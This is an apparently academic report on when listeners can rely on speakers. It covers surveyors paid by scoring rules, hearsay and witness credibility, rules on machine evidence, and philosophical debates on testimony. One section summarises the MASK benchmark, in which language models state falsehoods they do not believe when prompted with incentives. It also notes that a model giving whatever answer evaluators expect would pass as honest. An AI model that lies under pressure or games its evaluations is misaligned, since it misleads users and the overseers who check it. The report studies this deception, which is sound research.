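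This works only if she expects someone to find out the state of the roof. The buyer has to open up the boarding on some roofs, or he will have nothing to compare her figures with, but he can save money by checking one roof in ten at random and making the deduction ten times as large. He cannot safely replace these checks with the opinion of the firm's inspector. She would then report the probability that the inspector will call the roof sound, because a scoring rule gives a speaker reason to report her belief about whatever determines the payment. Friedl and colleagues found the same problem in training by a fallible checker.

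A scoring rule can also fail when someone else offers the speaker more to exaggerate than she expects to lose by it. Suppose the deduction is £1,000 times the squared difference, and the seller promises her £100 if the sale goes through. She thinks the probability that the roof is sound is 0.70, and she knows that the buyer will sign if she reports anything above 0.75. By reporting 0.76, she adds £3.60 to her expected deduction and earns £100. A quadratic rule adds little to the expected deduction for a small exaggeration, which may be enough to secure the sale.

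The buyer would have to multiply the squared difference by nearly £28,000 before this one stopped paying. At that rate, even a truthful surveyor would expect to lose about £5,800 on such a roof, and the buyer would have to add that to her basic fee to persuade her to take the job. It would be simpler to find out whether the seller is paying her, or to forbid such payments. The calculation also assumes that she cares only about her average earnings. A surveyor who hates the risk of a big deduction may give an answer closer to 0.5 than what she believes.

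In their last experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let 276 students choose whether to record a true video or a false one. When both paid the same, at least 90 per cent chose the true one. When a false video paid double, but only if a viewer believed it, 67 per cent still chose the true one. When it paid double whether or not anyone believed it, only 18 per cent did. The researchers conclude that many of the students had been truthful because they thought the truth would be more convincing, a belief that the study's results show is mostly mistaken. If the researchers are right, knowing how bad listeners are at noticing lies might lead some speakers to lie more.

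The students made up news stories in an experiment that invited them to, so they probably felt less guilt than a surveyor who hides rot would. Still, the buyer should not assume that a dislike of lying will outweigh a large commission.

### Questioning a witness

Courts depend heavily on questioning because they do not pay witnesses according to their accuracy. Suppose the roof leaks, and the buyer sues the seller for hiding the rot. A neighbour testifies that the surveyor told him before the sale that the rafters were rotten. If the buyer's lawyer uses this testimony to prove the rot, the surveyor's statement is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered as evidence that what it says is true. Common-law courts traditionally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions.

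The usual explanation is that any statement can go wrong in four ways, and the opposing lawyer can test for them only if the person who made it is there to be cross-examined.

| Risk | What may have gone wrong | What a lawyer could ask the surveyor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | She took old stains for rot. | How close did you get to the rafters, and what light did you have? |
| Memory | She confused this roof with another she saw that week. | Did you make notes at the time? |
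| Narration | By "rotten" she meant shabby, and the neighbour thought she meant decayed. | What exactly did you mean by "rotten"? |
| Sincerity | She hoped to scare off buyers because her brother wanted the house. | Do you know anyone else who was interested in it? |

Of these, only sincerity concerns whether she believed her statement. Perception and memory are part of her competence. Narration belongs to neither sincerity nor competence, since she could be right about the roof and say what she thinks, yet leave the neighbour with a false belief. The earlier formula for *t* and *c* leaves out this risk, because it applies only if the buyer understands her.

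The lawyer can ask the neighbour whether he heard her correctly, but the neighbour knows nothing about her brother or her torch. If she were in court, the lawyer could ask her for details and compare them with her notes, the photographs and each other. A liar would have to invent answers that fitted evidence she might not have seen. This is a better test than watching for blushes, since Nicolson and Auchie report that a witness's consistency and detail have some value as signs of accuracy, unlike most of what people look for in her face.

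Whether the surveyor's sincerity matters also depends on what the lawyer wants to prove. Suppose the seller was also at the fence, and the lawyer offers the remark only to show that the seller heard a warning about the roof. The remark is then not hearsay, because the court needs to know only that the surveyor said it and the seller heard it, not whether the surveyor believed it.

### Credibility and reliability

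Judges distinguish a witness's credibility from her reliability. Nicolson and Auchie explain that "credibility" usually refers to whether a witness is telling the truth, and "reliability" to whether her honest testimony is likely to be accurate. In *Gilbert v Bottle* (2011), a judge in British Columbia observed that a witness may sincerely try to be truthful but be unable to perceive, recall or describe events well enough to be reliable. Reliability in this sense is close to what this report calls competence, but it also includes the ability to describe things clearly.

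The Scottish High Court distinguished credibility from reliability slightly differently in *Jenkins v HMA* (2011). It held that a credible person is one whom others believe, which they may judge in the moment, and that a reliable person is one in whom they can place confidence, which may require knowing her track record. This seems to get the evidence the wrong way round. The lie-detection studies suggest that people judge sincerity badly in the moment, and a witness's history of lying is surely at least as relevant to her sincerity as to her accuracy.

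In *Gage v HMA* (2011), the same court refused to admit a psychologist's evidence about ordinary witnesses because it held that jurors can assess credibility and reliability from their own experience. Nicolson and Auchie reply that the research shows otherwise, and that an expert on reliability could explain how distance, stress or delay affects memory without saying whether anyone is lying.

The case for checking a speaker's reliability is strong, because honest mistakes do great damage. Witnesses had identified the wrong person in an estimated 74 to 90 per cent of United States convictions later overturned by DNA evidence. Many of those witnesses must have believed what they said, so a jury that tested only their sincerity would have learned little about whether to convict.

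### When a machine makes the statement

A court deciding whether to rely on a damp meter asks whether the meter works and whether someone used it properly, not whether it was sincere. American hearsay rules apply only to statements by people, so they generally don't cover a machine's output. Under the rules on expert evidence, an expert witness who has used a machine must show that her methods are reliable.

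But someone who is not an expert may also want to tell the court what a machine said. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a victim or a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. He looks to hearsay law for a solution. The case is similar to that of the neighbour at the fence, since the officer would be repeating a conclusion whose source the defence could not question.

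A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have tested the reliability of machine-generated evidence without testing sincerity. According to the wording reported by Law360, the rule covered evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would have counted as expert testimony if it came from a human witness. Such evidence would have had to meet the same standards as expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule exempted basic scientific instruments.

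Officials are now close to abandoning the rule. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the committee decided a year later not to advance it to the next stage of approval, and that no version could take effect for more than three years. In October 2026 the committee heard from panels of experts, who struggled to say how "AI-generated" conclusions differ from those of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

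Testing only the method makes sense for a damp meter, which has no beliefs about the roof to conceal. It less clearly suits a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A language model may answer a question correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in another because someone has given it a reason to.

### Comparing what a model says with what it says under pressure

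Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a fact that they could check, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020 (it was 11.4 per cent). Each example has a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance by asking for a press statement or a grant proposal that would look better with a different fact in it.

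The researchers then ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions on related details. They treat the answer as the model's belief only if it stays consistent. Another language model works out which answer each reply amounts to, and a program makes two comparisons:

- between the statement under pressure and the belief, which measures honesty (truthfulness, in the present terminology);
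- between the belief and the facts, which measures accuracy (competence).

The model has lied if its statement contradicts its belief, but not if it avoids the question or has no consistent belief. A model that wrongly believed the poverty rate was below 5 per cent, but said under pressure that it was above, would count as lying even though its statement was correct, as Ibbieta lied about Gris.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten well-known ones, the proportion of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. None of the leading models was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, since many replies were evasive. The researchers designed the prompts to tempt the models to lie, so these rates do not measure how often they lied in ordinary use. The models date from early 2025 or before,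 and their developers have since released much more capable ones.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose steeply with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A developer who tested only whether a model's neutral answers were correct would have seen improvement and missed the lying.

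Some of the fall in honesty may come from how the test is scored. The test can count a model as lying only if the model has a consistent belief, and larger models gave consistent answers more often. A small model that contradicts itself isn't counted as lying, but that doesn't make it more truthful. Even so, larger models clearly did not become honest just by becoming better informed.

Ren and colleagues tried two ways of making two small Llama 2 models more honest. Both helped, but neither came close to stopping the lies. Telling the models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Altering the models' internal activity to resemble that of a model prompted to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points.

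There are two reasons to be cautious about calling these statements lies. First, the automatic scoring agreed with human labels in 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150, so some of the supposed lies are scoring mistakes. Second, a model writing a press statement for a client may be playing a role rather than sincerely asserting what it writes. To check the second possibility, Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's replies by taking it out of its role and asking whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched their classification in 83.6 per cent of cases, which suggests that it could at least distinguish its false statements from its true ones.

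The test can also miss lies, because it detects one only if the model answers truthfully when nobody presses it. A model that had learned to give whatever answer its evaluators expected would give the same answer both times and pass as honest. It would also pass as accurate on facts that the evaluators knew.

### Do language models have beliefs?

Ren and colleagues accept that people disagree about whether language models believe anything. They use "belief" to mean an answer that a model gives consistently across related questions when it has no incentive to deceive.

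A sceptic will say that talk of a model's beliefs is only a habit of speech. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model only predicts which words are likely to follow others. On this view, it has no more beliefs about the roof than a dictionary does, and MASK has compared two pieces of text rather than a statement and a belief.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann think this argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, not for holding true beliefs, but animals that kept track of predators tended to leave more descendants. Likewise, a system trained only to predict text might predict it better by keeping track of what is true. Experiments are needed to find out whether any particular model does this.

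Levinstein and Herrmann are much less hopeful about the experiments people had tried. Some researchers had looked inside language models for a pattern of activity that differs between true and false sentences, hoping to use it to tell what a model believed and so detect lies. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two such methods, and both failed when the sentences were changed in very simple ways, such as by adding "not". If a detector classifies both "the roof is sound" and "the roof is not sound" as true, it is evidently measuring something other than belief.

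Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model has had a chance to learn.
- Coherence: it fits together logically, so that the model does not accept both a sentence and its denial.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, for roofs as well as for capital cities.
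- Use: the model relies on it when it produces its answers.

Ren and colleagues' questions are relevant to some of these. The repeated and indirect questions test coherence, and capable models answered more than 70 per cent of the neutral questions correctly. But MASK covers only what models write, so it cannot show directly that one internal state produces the consistent answers or that the model uses that state.

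Ren and colleagues cite other research as evidence of accuracy and use. One system trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept an internal record of the board, although it had never been shown one. Researchers have also found that when a model has stored a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it uses that fact in answers to many different questions. These findings are some evidence of both accuracy and use, at least on simple matters, but they don't show that a model has a settled view on whether a particular roof is sound, or that it consults that view before it speaks.

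The sceptic has another argument, which does not depend on whether models represent facts. A language model can write as a salesman, a scientist or a child, and the polite assistant that answers neutral questions may be one more character. If so, the assistant's answers are no more the model's own than the salesman's are, and a contradiction between them is only a disagreement between two characters.

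A buyer who consults such a system doesn't need to settle that question if he has a record of how often its answers were correct. Suppose the assistant is right about open roofs more often when it answers a neutral question than when it writes a seller's brochure. He should then ask neutrally, whoever is speaking. The dispute matters more when the roof is boarded and nobody can check the answer. If the model has one view of the roof, which it uses whenever it answers truthfully, its good record on open roofs is some reason to rely on its neutral answer here too. If it only produces the answer expected of a helpful assistant, it is much closer to the checker-pleaser.

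## Whether a listener can gain knowledge from a speaker who does not believe her own words

A buyer can sensibly rely on a source with a good record before anyone has settled what, if anything, it believes. Philosophers who study testimony have mostly asked about knowledge, which demands more than sensible reliance. Suppose the surveyor says that the roof is sound, the buyer believes her, and she is right. His belief is true, but that is not enough for knowledge, because he could have reached a true belief by tossing a coin. On a long-standing view, he knows that the roof is sound only if she knew it. Knowing something requires believing it, so on that view a surveyor who does not believe her own reports could never give him knowledge of what she tells him, however often the reports were correct.

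### The transmission view

According to the transmission view, testimony passes knowledge from one person to another. In its strict form, the view holds that a listener knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, quote one defender, the philosopher Robert Audi: "I cannot (testimonially) give you knowledge that p without knowing that p". Angus Ross and Michael Welbourne have said much the same. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare a speaker without knowledge to a friend who offers to settle a bar bill but has no money either.

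The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attributes much of the view's appeal to an analogy with memory. A person can know something by remembering it only if she knew it before, and testimony supposedly works between people as memory works within one person. *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge* (Yu 2026) points out that the view also seems to exclude luck. If the speaker knows, her belief is already connected to the facts, and the listener's belief can have the same connection.

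Michael Dummett stated a weaker version. He required only that, when news passes through several people, the first of them know it by some means other than testimony. Paul Faulkner has defended a version of this requirement, as did Tyler Burge until 2013.

Defenders of the strict form can answer some apparent counterexamples. In one from Carter and Nickel, Rupert has laryngitis, so his eight-year-old son phones the internet company and repeats the instructions to him without understanding them. Rupert learns how to fix his router from a child who does not know how. But a defender can say that the boy is only passing on words, as an answering machine would, and is not testifying.

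### The teacher and the liar

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey looked for speakers whom nobody could dismiss in that way. One is Stella, a fourth-grade teacher and devout Christian who believes that creationism is true and evolutionary theory false. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that she holds her view on faith. She does not want to impose it on her pupils, and she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. So she takes careful notes from reliable library books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils do not know what she thinks, and they believe her. According to Lackey, they gain knowledge that Stella lacks, because she does not believe what she tells them.

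Lackey's other speaker, Bertha, has a head injury that leaves her with a compulsion to lie about the wild animals she sees. A neurosurgeon cannot repair the lesion responsible, so he makes a second one without telling anyone. It distorts her beliefs about animals in a pattern that exactly offsets her lies. When Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, and because she lies, she says it was a deer. Nearly everything she says about wild animals is therefore correct, though she believes none of it. Lackey holds that when Bertha tells Henry she saw a deer nearby and he believes her, he knows that she did.

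Lackey concludes that whether a listener can gain knowledge from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, not on whether the speaker believes them. She calls this the statement view of testimony. Yu quotes her as writing that "unreliable believers can nonetheless be reliable testifiers".

### Replies about the teacher

Faulkner grants that Stella's pupils know how humans evolved, and he gives up the strict form of the view. He replies that her case shows only that a speaker can pass on what other people know. The library books draw on the work of biologists who knew this, and the pupils' knowledge comes from those biologists, even though Stella, who passed it on, lacks it.

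This is a good reply to the case as Lackey tells it. Stella bases her lesson on the books rather than her faith, so a pupil who knew this would have no reason to doubt the lesson on discovering what she believed. But Faulkner has conceded that the speaker need not believe what she says. Lackey can also accept all his facts and argue that the biologists matter because they made Stella's statements reliable. To choose between the two explanations, we need a case in which the statements are reliable but nobody in the chain knows them to be true.

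Audi instead poses a dilemma. If the pupils rely on Stella's word alone, he argues, their belief is unsafe, meaning that it could easily have been false, because she would teach whatever the school required. If they also have reason to think the school requires only what is true, they know, but not from testimony alone.

The first half of this fits some teachers. In Lackey's original 1999 version, a Catholic school requires its staff to teach evolution whatever they think of it. If the school could just as easily have required creationism, the pupils were lucky to be taught evolution. But Stella, in the later version, follows the evidence, and would have taught something else if the library books had supported it.

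Carter and Nickel object that the second half of the dilemma proves too much. Pupils nearly always have some reason to think that schools teach truths, so by Audi's standard hardly anything they learn in a classroom would count as knowledge from testimony, although classrooms are where we would look for typical examples. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, adds that children would respond in the same way to a teacher who believed the lesson, so if they depend on that teacher's word, they depend just as much on an unbelieving teacher's. In any case, this half of the dilemma concerns only how to classify what the pupils know. Someone who has to act on a statement can use whatever background reasons he has, and it need not matter to him if his knowledge rests partly on his own reasoning.

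Sebastian Kletzl denies that Stella asserts anything she disbelieves. A lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* may attribute one claim to Plato and state the next without mentioning him, but she is describing the dialogue throughout. If a student asked her to justify the second claim, she would point to the text, just as Stella would point to the biologists. Kletzl therefore takes Stella to mean that, according to biologists, modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She believes and knows that biologists say this. If Kletzl is right, Stella is truthful, and her case is not an example of a listener gaining knowledge from an untruthful speaker.

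Carter and Nickel reply that pupils in a science lesson conclude that humans evolved, not that some people say so, and that Stella knows this and adds no qualification. Kletzl's test also seems to apply to too many speakers. Most biology teachers have never dug up a *Homo erectus* fossil and would cite the same books if a pupil challenged them, but they are still teaching biology, not the contents of books. In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben argues more generally against claims that speakers like Stella secretly believe what they say, assert something else, or assert nothing.

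Faulkner and Elizabeth Fricker also argue that taking a speaker's word for something means, in part, believing that she knows it. Stella's pupils falsely believe that she knows what she teaches, they say, and a belief that rests on a false belief is not knowledge. Graham and Bachman answer that such a belief is sometimes knowledge. For example, a buyer who counts 41 broken tiles when there are only 40 still knows that he needs more than a dozen new ones. The pupils' mistake seems about as harmless, because the lesson would be just as well founded if they knew what Stella thought. A buyer who wrongly assumes that his surveyor believes her report may be making a much worse mistake, since her disbelief could be due to rot that she has seen and he has not.

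### Is the liar correct by luck?

Critics of the Bertha case say that she is correct only by luck. Yu calls the case the least stable of Lackey's examples but does not reject it outright. A liar's statements stay true only under very special conditions, so Henry's belief may look like an accident. A liar also violates the usual norms for telling people things.

Once the surgeon had made the second lesion, it was no accident that Bertha said "deer" when there was a deer, although Henry was lucky that she had met Dr Jones. Graham explains this with the idea of a safe basis for belief. A person holds a true belief on a safe basis if he would not easily have been mistaken in forming a belief in that way. If the animal had been a horse, Bertha would have said "horse", and Henry would have believed that instead. The officers in "The Wall" did not have a safe basis for their belief, because Ibbieta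 would still have sent them to the cemetery if Gris had stayed with his cousins.

The objection has more force for a listener who has to keep relying on Bertha. Suppose that she sees only deer and horses, and that each lesion takes effect nine times in ten, independently of the other. She is correct when both take effect or neither does, which is 82 per cent of the time, as often as surveyor B. But B is usually correct because she judges well and says what she thinks, while Bertha's false beliefs and misreports usually cancel out. Suppose Henry knows all this and starts at even odds. When Bertha reports a deer, he should think it 82 per cent likely that she saw one, but only 10 per cent likely if he then learns that she said what she believed. If another surgeon repaired one of her lesions, nine in ten of her statements would be false, so making her more truthful would make her less reliable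 unless someone also corrected her beliefs.

### A discovery that nobody in the chain believes

Bertha's case is also a problem for the chain form, since nobody before Henry believes that there is a deer. Carter and Nickel wanted a more ordinary example. They first imagine a creationist researcher, Bella, who finds remarkable fossils and writes in a report that, by scientific standards, they prove that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She shows the report only to Stella, who teaches the claim to her class, though neither of them believes it. But Stella could have learned the same fact from any introductory textbook, so perhaps knowledge reached her class by that route.

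Their main case, "Grant Scholars", avoids this problem because it concerns a new discovery. A theory in physics predicts a particle, φ, that nobody has observed. Observing it would be compelling evidence against a religious doctrine that three brilliant physicists, A, B and C, all believe. A religious foundation gives them unconditional grants, and each builds a laboratory, expecting to show that φ does not appear. Then A observes it and sends a paper to *Nature*, which asks B and C to review it. They repeat the experiment and confirm the result, and the journal publishes the paper. None of the three comes to believe that φ exists, and we can suppose that the editor doesn't either. Stella, who shares their faith, reads the paper and teaches her physics class that φ exists. If her students now know this, they are the first people in the chain who do.

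Carter and Nickel argue that this case survives the replies to the earlier cases. No textbook contains the result. Stella's course is an elective and she chooses its content, so she is not merely teaching what the school demands. Against Kletzl, they argue that she cannot know that φ exists "according to A", because A does not believe that φ exists. This last answer is weak, since Stella can know that A asserted it in print. But Kletzl would still have to explain how the students get from "A's paper says that φ exists" to "φ exists" when nobody in the chain knows that φ exists.

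Carter and Nickel find the same pattern in a courtroom case, which may be easier to accept than three physicists who confirm a result and still disbelieve it. In their variation on *The Brothers Karamazov*, Dmitri did kill his father. His fiancée, Katerina, has heard all the evidence but cannot believe that he is guilty. When a lawyer asks her whether the evidence suggests that he did it, she says yes, because she can see that the court will think so. A visitor who has just walked in learns from her that the evidence points to Dmitri. Katerina knows how other people will weigh the evidence, but she applies a different standard herself.

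A reader of *Nature* who heard only that the physicists disbelieved their own result should still be worried, because scientists who doubt their own findings usually have a relevant reason, such as a suspicion that the detector is faulty. The reader could ignore the physicists' disbelief only if he knew that it came entirely from their doctrine and that he had already taken into account any evidence for that doctrine.

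Burge accepted that cases of this kind are counterexamples to the chain form. In a 2013 postscript to the article in which he had defended it, he proposed that the knowledge belongs to the chain as a whole. He compared mathematical proofs and scientific explanations, which can give people knowledge even though no individual has full control of them. One case he discussed was Graham's, in which a creationist teacher who has mastered the study of fossils finds one on a school trip and correctly tells the class, without believing it, that an extinct creature once lived there. Other people know what such fossils show, and their knowledge, combined with the teacher's own, supports what the children learn.

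Carter and Nickel suspect that this is dogmatic. An instrument that gives its readings in plain words can provide its user with knowledge without knowing anything, and they ask why human testimony should be different. Burge answers that human testimony is reliable because people understand and reason, so its reliability is no accident. That is plausible for the physicists, who did everything well except draw the conclusion, but much less plausible for Bertha, whose statements are reliable because of two injuries. Burge's proposal also gives up the connection between knowledge and truthfulness that the transmission view seemed to offer. If a chain of people can know something that none of them believes, a listener can get that knowledge from an untruthful speaker.

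### Carrying information

In *Transferring Knowledge*, Graham (2000) had earlier rejected the comparison with handing over goods, arguing that testimony gives us knowledge because it carries information, as natural signs do. Tracks in the snow can carry the information that a quail has passed, because they would not be there otherwise. If students have been making fake quail tracks for fun, the same tracks show only that either a quail or a prankster made them. Similarly, a listener can learn from a statement only if, in the circumstances, he would not have understood someone to be saying it if it were false.

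On this account, a listener can fail to learn even from a speaker who knows what she is talking about and says what she believes. In one of Graham's examples, a father visits his mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson is well. He knows this is true, but he would have said the same if the boy had been ill, to spare her feelings. She does not learn from him that her grandson is well. The father says what he believes, but he is an indifferent speaker here because his statement does not depend on his belief.

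A reliable statement may not be enough to give a listener knowledge either. In one example, the army of a small country bribes or threatens newspaper reporters to write that the president has been assassinated, whether or not it happens. The assassination succeeds. One reporter, Andy, refused to cooperate, and he reports the assassination because he saw it. Jenny happens to read his article, but she would have believed any of the other papers. Graham holds that she does not know that the president is dead, since the other papers would have reported the death even if the assassination had failed.

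| Speaker | Does the speaker believe the statement? | Could the listener easily have heard the same thing if it were false? | Does the listener come to know it, according to Graham? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher with the fossil | No | No | Yes |
| Bertha | No | No | Yes |
| The father at the hospital | Yes | Yes, from him | No |
| Andy | Yes | Yes, from other papers | No |

Graham chose these cases to separate belief from learning. He accepts that the two usually go together, and thinks this is why the transmission view is so attractive. Not everyone shares his intuitions about the cases. In an earlier story by Gilbert Harman, a reader sees a true report of an assassination while everyone else has heard an official denial. Harman thought she did not know about the assassination, but William Lycan thought she did.

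Graham also disagrees with Lackey about whether the speaker's statement has to be reliable, as she holds, or what the listener understands the speaker to have said. Suppose that Alan sees blue skies as yellow and also uses the word "blue" to mean yellow. When his friend Eddie phones to ask about the weather, Alan says that the sky is blue, meaning that it is yellow. Eddie takes him to mean blue, and he is right about the sky. Graham counts this as knowledge from testimony, whereas Lackey would not, because Alan never asserted that the sky was blue. The disagreement is partly about how to classify Eddie's knowledge, and Eddie can act on what he knows without resolving it.

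### Recent arguments

Yu agrees with Lackey that the strict form is false, but relies mainly on a third case of hers, in which the speaker is truthful. A surgeon wrongly tells Millicent that her eyesight has become unreliable. She has good reason to believe him but keeps trusting her eyes, sees a badger in a field and tells her friend Bradley. She does not know that there was a badger, because she ought to have doubted what she saw. Bradley, who has heard nothing from the surgeon, does seem to know. *In Defence of Transmission* (2015), which takes the other side, also treats this as the most powerful objection. But Millicent believes what she says, even though her belief is not justified, so the case leaves open whether people can learn from speakers who do not believe what they say. Yu would replace the strict form with a requirement that the listener have an adequate route to the truth,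 and the speaker's knowledge would be only one way to provide it.

*Testimonial authority and knowledge transmission* (2025) argues from Bayesian updating that a speaker's knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for the listener's. What the listener should believe after hearing her depends partly on how probable he thought the claim was beforehand. Suppose that knowing something requires a probability of at least 95 per cent. A builder and a surveyor each inspect a roof. Both are truthful, each is right nine times in ten, and they do not tend to make the same mistakes. If they start at even odds and each concludes that the roof is sound, each should be 90 per cent sure, so neither knows. A buyer who also starts at even odds and hears both should reach odds of 81 to 1, or about 98.8 per cent, so he may know that the roof is sound even though neither of them does. Another buyer, who had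 good reason to think the roof only 10 per cent likely to be sound and heard only the surveyor, should end up at 50 per cent. Even if the surveyor had since removed the boarding and come to know that the roof was sound, he could not gain that knowledge from her unless he learned that she had done so.

### Knowing and acting

The buyer does not need knowledge to act. At his original stakes, he should sign when surveyor B calls the roof sound, even though he can be only 82 per cent sure that it is. Few philosophers would say that he knows the roof is sound, since she calls 18 per cent of rotten roofs sound. Graham would say that her word does not carry the information that the roof is sound.

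Knowledge is not always enough, either. Suppose the buyer has heard both the builder and the surveyor and is 98.8 per cent sure that the roof is sound, but would lose 100 units if it is rotten and gain only 1 if it is sound. He should sign only if he is more than about 99 per cent sure, so he should walk away or have the roof checked again. Some philosophers would say that he no longer knows the roof is sound when so much is at stake, and others would say that he knows but should not rely on it, but the calculation is the same on both views.

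Whether someone has knowledge can also depend on facts he has no access to. Bribes and threats that Jenny has never heard of prevent her from knowing that the president is dead, so she cannot take that failure into account when she decides whether to leave the country. If Lackey is right, an operation that nobody has told Henry about enables him to know that there is a deer nearby. Suppose he now hears that Bertha compulsively lies about animals, but hears nothing about the second lesion. He should then stop acting on her statements, even though they are as reliable as before.

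## Relying on a statement and trusting a person

If Henry also heard about the second lesion, he could again act on what Bertha says about animals. But he would be using her much as he uses a thermometer, and it would be odd to say that he trusted her. Peet, in *Testimonial Worth*, describes two versions of her story. In one, the surgeon falsely tells her parents that he has cured her, and they take her at her word as they would anyone else. In the other, he explains what he did, and they treat her saying "I saw a deer" as a reliable sign of a deer. Her parents can be equally confident about the deer in both versions, and equally likely to be right.

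Several philosophers think the difference still matters, because someone who trusts a speaker has a claim on her that he would lack if he only relied on her statements. If they are right, a listener may have reason to care whether she is truthful even when her truthfulness doesn't affect how likely her statements are to be true.

### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier argues that trusting someone means depending on her good will, whereas people can rely on someone's habits, fears or self-interest. Shoppers who no longer trust each other not to poison the food on the shelves may still rely on everyone's fear of the security guards. A buyer who pays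 his surveyor by a scoring rule relies on her in this sense, because he expects her to report what she believes in order to protect her fee.

Good will is not quite the right test, though. In *Group Testimony?*, Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker who wrote about detecting lies) repeats two counterexamples from Richard Holton. A woman may trust her estranged husband to look after their children although there is little good will between them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Miranda Fricker suggests that trusting people means relying on them to act competently and for the right sort of reason, such as the husband's love for his children.

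If a person accepts someone's trust, that trust becomes one of the reasons she should act on, and she can betray it. A neighbour who agrees to feed someone's cat and then lets it go hungry has betrayed the owner. A friend of the owner who also trusted her may feel let down, but she has not betrayed him, because she had no agreement with him.

Miranda Fricker uses this account of trust to explain Edward Craig's distinction in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) between a good informant and a source of information. A friend who comes home with a sunburnt nose is a source of information about the afternoon's weather. He becomes an informant if someone asks him about it and he answers. A good informant is likely to be right, is willing to share what he knows, and shows signs that let others recognise this. Craig says people in this situation treat each other as "subjects with a common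 purpose".

The buyer can merely rely on the surveyor, or he can trust her. If he sees her put a foot on a rafter and quickly step back, he learns something about the roof, but she has told him nothing. He cannot complain if the rafter turns out to be sound, though he could if he had asked her about it and she had answered carelessly. Similarly, Kant would have let a neighbour down if she had asked him the time and he had read it off a watch he knew to be unreliable without warning her.

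### Giving one's word

According to the assurance view of testimony, this relationship also gives the listener a special reason to believe what he hears. Its best-known defenders are Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman. *Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran 2005) argues that a speaker who tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this is what makes her words a reason to believe it. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. On his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the surveyor tells the buyer that the roof is sound only if he recognises that she intends to give him a reason to believe it and that she intends him to get that reason by recognising her intention. A thermometer has no intentions, so it cannot tell anyone anything in this sense, and a wrong reading is not a breach of trust.

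Moran argues that we cannot explain what a speaker does if we treat her statement as ordinary evidence. Applied to the roof, his argument runs as follows:

1. A water stain on the ceiling is evidence of a leak whether or not anyone wants the buyer to see it.
2. If he learns that someone painted it there to make him believe in a leak, it loses its value as evidence.
3. The surveyor's report is also something that a person produced on purpose to make him believe something.
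4. So if her report were only evidence, the fact that she chose to make it should count against it. He should prefer an unguarded sign of what she thinks, such as the step back from the rafter.
5. But listeners do not normally see it as a defect that a speaker chose to tell them something. If she had said "the roof is sound" in her sleep, her words would have been unguarded, but she would not have told him anything.
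6. Her report must therefore give him a different kind of reason, which comes from her freely taking responsibility for its truth.

The fourth step claims too much. The painted stain is poor evidence because someone who paints stains might do so whether or not the roof leaks. A deliberate sign is good evidence if the person would probably not have made it had it been false. Surveyor B's opinion is right 90 per cent of the time and her reports are correct 82 per cent of the time, so a buyer who could read her reactions perfectly would do better to watch her than to listen. But if he misread one reaction in five, perhaps because she sometimes steps back from spiders, he would reach the right answer only 74 per cent of the time. She can write her report in words he will understand, which can make it better evidence than an unguarded sign.

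The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a related argument that an assurance is not evidence. An assurance supports a claim only because the speaker intended it to, whereas a fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it. But evidence can depend on intention. A deposit is evidence that a buyer is serious only because he paid it on purpose.

Moran is more convincing about how people normally listen. A buyer who asks his surveyor a question does not usually examine her answer as evidence, as he would a footprint, and she might well be offended if he did.

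### Guarantees from unreliable speakers

The main objection to the assurance view is that anyone can give her word, even if her statements are unreliable. The surveyor who calls every roof sound could add "I guarantee it" to each report, and her likelihood ratio would still be 1. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, agrees that a verbal guarantee on its own leaves the listener no better off, because the speaker could be lying, careless or incompetent.

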